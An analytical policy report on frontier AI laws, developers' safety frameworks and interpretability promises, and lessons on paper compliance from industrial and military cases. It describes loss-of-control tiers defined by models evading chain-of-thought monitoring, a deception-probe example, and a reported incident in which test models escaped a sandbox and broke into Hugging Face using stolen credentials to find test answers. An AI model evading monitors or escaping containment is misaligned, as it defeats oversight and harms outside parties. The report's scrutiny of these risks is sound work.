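No federal law had displaced any of the three laws by early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and members of Congress have proposed pre-empting it. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

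Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. California and New York can already let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if those rules also required comparable independent audits.

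## What do developers promise about understanding model internals?

OpenAI's legal framework for its most capable models does not mention interpretability. Anthropic has promised more, but it did so in a voluntary policy and a list of public goals. It retired the most detailed goal in October 2026.

Both companies write one document to satisfy the law and another to describe their own approach. Under SB 53, California can enforce promises in the legal document, but perhaps not those in the voluntary one. The force of a promise therefore depends on which document it is in as well as how firmly it is worded.

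### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI makes no promise to study its models' internals in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. The document is the company's full framework under California's SB 53, but it is only a public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice. The longer version could contain something on interpretability that the summary leaves out.

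OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets out how the company itself wants to manage severe risks. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and explained that the new document applies the framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI can try out a demanding practice there before deciding whether to put it in the document that California enforces.

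OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and its legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. A lawyer for the state could argue that at least this appendix is part of the published framework. OpenAI could reply that referring readers to the appendix does not amount to a promise to follow it.

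### Loss of control and written reasoning

OpenAI comes closest to the subject in its three risk tiers for loss of control. The tiers depend partly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another model read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI defines them roughly as follows:

- **Tier 1.** The model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to.
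- **Tier 2.** The model is about as useful as an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably escape detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring.
- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is so stealthy that people who monitor its behaviour and its chain of thought cannot reliably tell whether it is evading human control.

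Suppose testers ask a model to hide a flaw in software while another model monitors its chain of thought. If expert reviewers miss the flaw and the chain of thought looks harmless, the testers have some evidence for Tier 2. They can get this evidence from the model's inputs and outputs alone, because a chain of thought is text that the model produces.

Tier 3 is defined as the point at which reading a model's reasoning and watching its behavior are no longer enough. Examining its activations would be an obvious next step, although the null results of Karvonen and colleagues are a reason not to expect too much from it. OpenAI does not mention this option, even as a research aim. It also does not assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether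 a model has reached a tier.

A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability from its testers. OpenAI makes some allowance for this by treating the abilities that testers can bring out as the minimum of what the model can do. It also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

If OpenAI applied the same caution strictly to loss of control, it would have a reason to study model internals, since better evidence might let it rule out a tier and avoid extra safeguards. But it describes this caution as a past practice rather than a rule. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, and warns that they may change substantially.

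### "State of the art" in a Californian document

OpenAI's promise to keep up with research could eventually matter more than the tiers. OpenAI commits to keeping its framework "state-of-the-art" and says its risk assessments include state-of-the-art evaluations. The EU's Code uses the same phrase, but the document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California can try to hold OpenAI to a standard that SB 53 does not impose. If a test based on a model's activations became clearly better at finding deceptive models than conversing with them, the attorney general could ask why OpenAI was not using it.

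OpenAI would have wide discretion in deciding whether an interpretability method has become state of the art. Its legal department, working with other staff, determines which updates the framework needs to remain state of the art. The company also reviews the framework's adequacy at least once a year, and may consider new safeguards and industry practices when it does. A company lawyer assessing a method might reasonably look at rival developers' frameworks, but those developers have the same legal incentive to promise little.

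OpenAI's framework mentions model parameters only in the chapter on security, where OpenAI promises to encrypt unreleased weights, log access to them and require several people to approve that access. OpenAI also says it "may" consult independent evaluators, but it does not specify whether they would get white-box access.

### Anthropic's legal and voluntary documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that act and other legal requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The announcement listed the compliance framework's main contents as risk tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and responses to incidents, and did not mention interpretability.

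The two documents cover different risks. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic uses the compliance framework to assess cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other risks. The thresholds in the voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) also reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, whereas SB 53 defines the term to include much less severe harms.

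Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improve or competition grows. That protection is weaker for the interpretability promises below, because they all come from voluntary documents.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

The first version of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, grouped safety measures into levels, with stricter measures for more capable models. Anthropic did not yet know what the fourth level should require, so it offered a "possible sketch" that included enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on its own.

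Anthropic went further in its announcement of the policy, suggesting that it might need interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this. The standard would have been demanding, because a developer would have to explain what inside the model produced its good behaviour, not just report that it had behaved well in tests. But Anthropic presented the idea as a guess about future measures and did not commit to it.

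Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer contained the reference to interpretability. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company still had to make an affirmative case that identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would include "evidence on AI alignment" where relevant, but Anthropic did not specify what kind, so good results from simulated conversations might have been enough.

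On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It said the judgement was becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like, so it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy specified the safeguards each capability level would require. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

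Anthropic brought interpretability back in the new policy as part of its own plan. Once AI can automate research on a large scale, Anthropic will assess its models' behaviour systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour. Anthropic kept the same wording in version 3.4.

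At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, supported by some combination of restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. The recommendations do not mention interpretability. Anthropic says it has found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. This position fits Amodei's earlier opposition to a law that would require companies to use interpretability.

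One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for developers to make two years' normal AI progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, the gain in one year would be about 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects this rate. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

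Anthropic introduces its plan with the words "We will", but explains in a footnote that the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents. The detail on interpretability was in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets with dates. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but says it will openly grade its progress against them. The plan is therefore better classed as a stated aim than a binding commitment.

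| Document | Wording on internals or reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 1.0, 19 September 2023 | "progress on the science of interpretability" | Example, in a sketch of possible future measures |
| Anthropic, policy 2.2, 14 May 2025 | "evidence on AI alignment" | Interpretability absent |
| Anthropic, policy 3.0 and 3.4, 24 February and 8 July 2026 | "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" | Stated aim |
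| Anthropic, roadmap goal, 19 February 2026 | "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | Stated aim, retired on 19 October 2026 |
| OpenAI, legal framework, 28 May 2026 | "evade chain of thought monitoring" | Interpretability absent; monitoring appears only in the definitions of exploratory risk tiers |

### What Anthropic did about its goal

The roadmap goal was much more specific than the policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and retired targets, contains the full text. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic was to use interpretability alongside other techniques when assessing its models, and would aim for interpretability to reveal something that behavioural tests alone did not. Korznikov, Karvonen and their colleagues applied much the same standard when they compared interpretability tools with simpler alternatives. Anthropic also expected to try its assessments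 on models it had deliberately made misaligned, which would amount to a planted-behaviour test.

Anthropic planned to finish the assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For a model used only inside the company, it could finish within a "reasonable period" after deployment, so staff could be relying on the model before the assessment was complete.

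Anthropic was highly confident that it would achieve the other parts of its plan for these assessments, but only moderately confident about interpretability. One concern was that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished by the initial release date. A study finished after release can still lead a company to retrain or withdraw the model, but it cannot inform the initial release decision.

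The goal also did not specify any interpretability finding that would delay a release. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with deployment. They could give an interpretability result great weight or none.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. All its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, although "not as extensively as we had intended". By its own account, Anthropic had therefore kept its promise to use interpretability. The more demanding part of the goal was for interpretability tools to reveal things that behavioural tests had missed, and Anthropic did not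 report whether they had.

Anthropic graded other work in the same update by comparing it with an alternative. It built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system's results with the best entries from people competing for rewards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic also tried a new check on its training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

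It could have reported on interpretability the same way, by stating how many problems its assessors found with the tools and how many without them. Even finding no extra problems would have been informative, as it was for the training-data check.

Anthropic then retired the goal while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. As of 19 October, it listed no new interpretability goal, though it promised to publish more of its thinking. Anthropic had earlier promised to avoid weakening goals simply because it could not achieve them, and it did not cite failure as its reason for retiring this one. The decision may have been a retreat, or the work may have become routine and no longer needed a deadline. Anthropic's statement about its system cards supports the second interpretation, but the missing comparison makes it hard to know how much the routine work achieves.

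Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold at which its policy calls for "meaningfully incorporating" interpretability. The plan in version 3.4 summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the roadmap no longer contains the goal that largely defined this phrase. An outsider could check whether Anthropic used interpretability, but would have no current public standard for judging whether the use was meaningful.

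Anthropic has made a firmer promise about reporting. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described there or to report noteworthy changes. It must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. If a report described an activation probe as a safeguard and Anthropic then stopped using it, Anthropic would normally have to disclose this in a later report, but it would not have to start using the probe again.

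## When do process duties become paper compliance?

Older management-based rules have sometimes cut pollution and sometimes produced little except documents. They have worked best where firms could gain from their own plans and outsiders could see the results, and badly where an honest finding would hurt the firm and reviewers read, at most, the paperwork.

Paper compliance means producing the required documents and structures without a process that affects decisions. A firm can do this without breaking the rule, because its documents may be complete and even accurate. AI laws are too new to have much of a track record, so the evidence has to come from factories, mines, a military aircraft and one city's hiring law. That evidence is patchy, and the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* says that claims about the merits of different types of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic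 research on which types work is lacking.

### Planning laws that cut pollution

The best evidence for process duties comes from laws like the Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted such laws in the 1990s, requiring each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

Other states had no such law, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare the two groups. She used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and asked whether releases of toxic chemicals changed more at plants with a planning duty. In outline, the comparison is

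effect of the law = change at plants with the duty − change at plants without it

Suppose average releases fall from 100 tonnes to 70 in states with a law, and from 100 to 80 elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is a cut of 10 tonnes, since releases would probably have fallen by the other 20 anyway. Bennear found that plants with the duty cut their total releases by more than plants without it. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means using less of a toxic chemical instead of catching it at the end of the pipe.

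Bennear's figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database in which plants report their own releases, so some of the fall could be a change in reporting. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. States that passed planning laws may also have been tightening other rules at the time.

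A plant pays for the chemicals it wastes, so the laws may have worked through the self-interest that Coglianese and Lazer described. The public register may have helped too, because neighbours and reporters could look up which plants released the most. Bennear's comparison does not separate these explanations.

### One safety system at several mines

*Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* describes a mining company whose sites all had the same corporate safety systems and standards but interpreted and applied them differently. Gunningham and Sinclair attribute part of the difference in safety to how much workers and managers trusted each other. In their second case study, a highly devolved system of responsibility became more centralised, and management-based rules imposed from outside failed to change what people did at the mines.

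Trust between workers and managers could matter. Suppose a mine's plan requires workers to report loose rock. If the foreman blames them for the hours lost when they do, they stop reporting, and the log for that month lists few hazards. An auditor who reads only the log will conclude that the mine has few hazards and a good system for finding them.

Process duties seem to have become something like paper compliance at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania before a collapse there. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair cite an investigation that found an atmosphere of mistrust, which had undermined safety reporting. The publisher's summary of their book *Managing Mining Hazards* (Federation Press) makes the strong general claim that audits, reporting and monitoring become fully effective only when trust and commitment support them.

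These are case studies, although Gunningham and Sinclair later extended the research, in *Building trust*, to ten sites at three coal companies. Poor safety could also cause distrust, since workers have good reason to distrust the managers of a dangerous mine. A legislature cannot do much with the finding directly, because it can require a reporting channel but cannot require workers to believe that using it is safe.

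### What a certificate can hide

ISO 14001 is a voluntary international standard for environmental management systems. To be certified, a firm must set environmental goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and review its progress, and an outside auditor then checks the system. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so it is a management-based rule.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, argue that a firm may want the certificate mainly to look good to customers and regulators, which gives it little reason to carry out the standard's requirements thoroughly. They compared facilities and found that environmental performance depended on the quality of implementation. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found that certified firms that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems did not perform significantly differently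 from firms without the standard.

"Not significantly different" does not rule out a small benefit. Facilities that implement a standard well may also be better run in other ways, so the standard may not account for all of their performance. Even so, customers who relied on the certificate could not tell the firms that worked at implementing the standard from those that did not.

### The Nimrod safety case

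On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage, where the crew could not get at the fire and no automatic system could put it out.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to identify what could cause a catastrophe and show that the dangers are under control. British regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

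BAE Systems, the aerospace company that did the first two phases of the work, listed the aircraft's hazards but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

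Haddon-Cave traces this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A team that thinks it already knows the answer only has to write the document. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished, but the team did not reconsider. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

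In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had taken no part in writing its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The ministry accepted it during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave also described how consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor".

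Audits of safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave found the same complaint in an earlier public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Nimrod is a single case, and Haddon-Cave studied it because it ended in disaster. Safety cases that work do not prompt inquiries, so his review cannot show how often safety cases fail. He still considers them "invaluable" and concludes that a competent one would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He wanted the military to call them "risk cases" and write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (December 2009). A later manual, the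 Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, devotes a chapter to common pitfalls.

### New York City's hiring audits

The closest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different races and sexes, publish the audit, and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid the use of a biased tool. It relies on applicants to avoid employers with bad results and on other discrimination laws to deter employers from using biased tools.

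For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices about four months after the law took effect. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found 13 notices and 18 audits, including two audits that employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them. Only 11 employers had published both.

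That looks like widespread noncompliance, but nobody can tell whether it is, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers can use the same product, and one can decide the law does not apply because its recruiters give interviews more weight than the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not cover them.

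The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The counts also do not describe the whole city, because the sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates and some notices may have gone to applicants by email.

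The published audits raise a different suspicion. Auditors report an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt an investigation. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, would score below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The published audits also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were small, which the city's rules allow.

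An employer's lawyer could easily have advised against publishing an audit. A published ratio of 0.7 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for staying silent, which is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. The city also depended on complaints to find violations, but applicants had no reason to know that an audit was missing and so could hardly complain about it. As far as Wright and colleagues knew, nobody had complained by the time they published.

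New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and its reviews of employers were inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the city had found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the city had missed.

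The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections should uncover more missing audits, but they will not by themselves stop an employer from escaping the law's scope by giving its tool slightly less weight.

### Auditing the system instead of the work

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for hollow audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors seldom have the time or skill to judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. A hospital auditor might confirm that surgeons meet every month to review deaths and keep minutes, without finding out whether the surgeons operate well.

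An organisation that is audited on its systems has a reason to build systems that are easy to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The systems may have little connection to the real work. Crews flew the Nimrod, for example, without knowing that the aircraft had a safety case. Or people may change the work to suit the audit, as when surgeons might turn away risky patients to keep the monthly figures low.

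A serious weakness of Power's theory is that it is hard to refute, because an audit can be called a ritual whether it finds nothing or a dozen minor faults. The planning laws Bennear studied also required systems and paperwork, and releases still fell, so the theory needs a way to predict when paperwork will matter.

Checking a system is also often sensible because nobody can inspect every weld or repeat every test. Records can expose bad work even when the people who kept them ignored them. Haddon-Cave could establish from BAE's own records that it had left the fatal hazard open. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, so the quality of an audit can vary a great deal under the same law.

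### When courts accept the symbol

American civil-rights law forbids discrimination at work but is fairly vague about what employers must do to prevent it. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded with anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to comply. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

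She calls such structures symbolic. A court may count a complaint office in the employer's favour even if the office never finds against a manager. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave complaint procedures formal weight in some harassment cases. An employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help on offer. Employers thus helped to define what the law required of them.

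The AI laws leave room for the same development. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but the developers themselves make up the industry whose consensus counts. If all the leading companies started including a diagram of the model's features in their model reports, a judge deciding whether a company's statement about deception was reasonable might accept the diagram as what careful companies do. The EU goes further by writing some deference into the law through a presumption of conformity, which authorities can rebut.

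One objection to Edelman is that the cases judges decide are an unusual sample. An employer with a good complaint office may settle the strong claims, so mostly weak ones reach a judge. The judge would then be right to find for the employer more often, but the rulings would look like deference. Another objection is that structures set up for show sometimes become effective. A firm may open a complaint office for appearances but hire someone who takes the job seriously.

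Courts also don't have to defer to a company's internal processes. The EU's Code of Practice says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, which directly guards against the problem Edelman describes. But if courts gave no credit for a sound internal process, companies would have one less reason to build it. Telling a sound process from a symbolic one is difficult, and judges are likely to find it harder with a neural network than with a complaint office.

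### Conditions that predict paper compliance

The cases suggest six warning signs:

- Outsiders cannot measure the result.
- The firm decides what the duty covers, and nobody reviews the decision.
- An honest finding would cost the firm more than silence.
- The people doing the work already assume the answer.
- The people who run the system, or decide about it, take no part.
- The people who check the work read only documents.

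Nobody has tested this list on a fresh set of rules, and no single item determines whether a duty becomes paper compliance. The pollution-planning laws seem to have worked even though they left plants free to ignore their own plans. A duty that meets most of the conditions at once, as the Nimrod safety case did, is much more worrying.

Interpretability clearly meets the condition that results be hard to measure, at least for now. A chemical plant can report pounds of a named substance, but an AI developer has no accepted unit for how well it understands a model. It can report how many features it examined or probes it trained, but these figures measure effort. A company could double them every year without learning anything that mattered for safety.

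The frontier laws' coverage rules are better designed than New York City's. They define the models they cover by computing power and the largest developers by revenue, so a company can't escape them by telling its staff to give a score less weight. But a developer still chooses whether its framework promises any study of internals, and the Code requires access to activations only where "appropriate". Like Wright's students, an outsider who finds no interpretability results in a Californian model report can't tell from the report alone whether the company broke a promise, never made one, or did the work and left it out of the summary. The outsider can rule out some of these explanations by reading the published framework.

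An honest finding can help or hurt the developer. If researchers discover why a coding model cheats on its tests, the company can fix the fault and sell a better product. A duty to look for problems might be enough in such cases, as with a chemical plant that discovers it is wasting solvent. But ambiguous signs that a model deceives its supervisors could delay a release. One would therefore expect developers to be more thorough in studying faults that annoy customers than faults that would delay a launch. If a company published both kinds of result, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

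The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" has a counterpart in AI companies, where each release without a catastrophe gives staff another reason to expect the next model to be fine. The Code gives this reasoning a limited legal role, since a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one can skip outside evaluation. Past experience is evidence of safety, but it is weaker when the new model can do things the old one could not. Similarly, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying provided little evidence about a hazard that arose only when fuel met a hot pipe.

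A team that expects to find nothing wrong can easily produce a striking picture to support its view. In his speech, Haddon-Cave repeated a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer, about the "illusion of pictures". Large coloured diagrams of a safety argument made both authors and readers overconfident, although nobody could judge the quality of the argument from the number of boxes. A map of a model's features can create the same overconfidence. If a report shows that a feature labelled "honesty" is active while the model answers questions about its goals, readers may feel that they have seen inside the model. But if the company would have released the model whatever the picture showed, the picture had no part in the safety decision.

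Probe results look more rigorous and can be just as idle. Suppose a developer runs a probe for deception on 10,000 of a model's answers, of which 20 are really deceptive. The probe catches 60% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- true alarms: 0.60 × 20 = 12
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

The developer now has about 112 alarms, roughly one in nine of them real. If someone reads all 112 and can tell which are real, the company has 12 examples of deception and a serious question to answer before release. If nobody does, the company can still write that "a deception probe flagged only 1.1% of answers", which is correct and sounds reassuring. The same probe ran on the same answers in both cases, and a reader of the report might not be able to tell whether anyone had identified the real alarms.

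Who takes part matters as much as what they find. Interpretability researchers may be the only people in the company who understand a probe, while the staff who trained the model may remember that it once tried to delete its logs. If the two groups never talk, the probe may be aimed at the wrong behaviour. The people who decide on the release also need to be involved, which may be difficult given Anthropic's doubts about finishing interpretability work in time. Gunningham and Sinclair's study of mines suggests a further problem. A researcher who expects trouble for delaying a launch may describe an odd result as "inconclusive", leaving no warning in the company's records.

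Finally, process duties can become paper compliance when checkers read only documents. Such a checker can confirm that a company has an interpretability procedure, that staff signed the report before release, and that the probe ran on the right version of the model. All of this would also be true of the company that never read its 112 alarms. To discover that failure, the checker would have to ask for the alarms and find out what anyone did about them. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser and access to BAE's reports, but it still approved a safety case with the fatal hazard marked "Open".

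## Have developers followed their frameworks since these became binding?

Nobody has yet proved that a developer broke its framework after California's SB 53 made frameworks binding in January 2026, but some accusations are plausible. The most specific come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety promises with what they publish. It has accused OpenAI twice, and OpenAI has denied a breach both times. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but under two laws older than SB 53.

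### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" promise

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. The company had not yet published its separate legal framework, so the first dispute was about its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity, which meant it could help someone cause significant damage.

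*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. Unlike filters that refuse a customer's request for malware, these safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place before the release.

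OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it explained that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The two readings are:

- **Midas Project:** high cyber risk → safeguards
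- **OpenAI:** high cyber risk *and* long-range autonomy → safeguards

Under OpenAI's interpretation of its framework, whether it complied depends on how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

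Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project and so is not neutral, but she also points to awkward wording in OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI writes in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

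The Midas Project also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a good argument, because a company that interprets its own framework on the day it releases a model can choose the reading that permits the release. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to a framework, but it does not explain when a clarification counts as a material change.

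The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute is about OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and giving it a "risk tier" from one to three in each. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

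OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. It had published evaluations of the models under that framework and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

This defence is reasonable for cyber risk, since a reader who knows that Astra is "critical" already knows roughly what a tier would tell them. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI could also point out that its framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", but a company can still assign an exploratory tier.

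Outsiders also cannot tell from the system cards or OpenAI's published replies whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them internally and left them out of the cards. In the first case, it probably broke its framework. In the second, it may have kept its commitment to assign tiers but neglected SB 53's separate duty to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

The maximum fine is just as uncertain, because three releases with four missing tiers each could count as three violations ($3 million) or twelve ($12 million).

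### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

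The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might have the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

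SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the OpenAI incident to be below the reporting threshold. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

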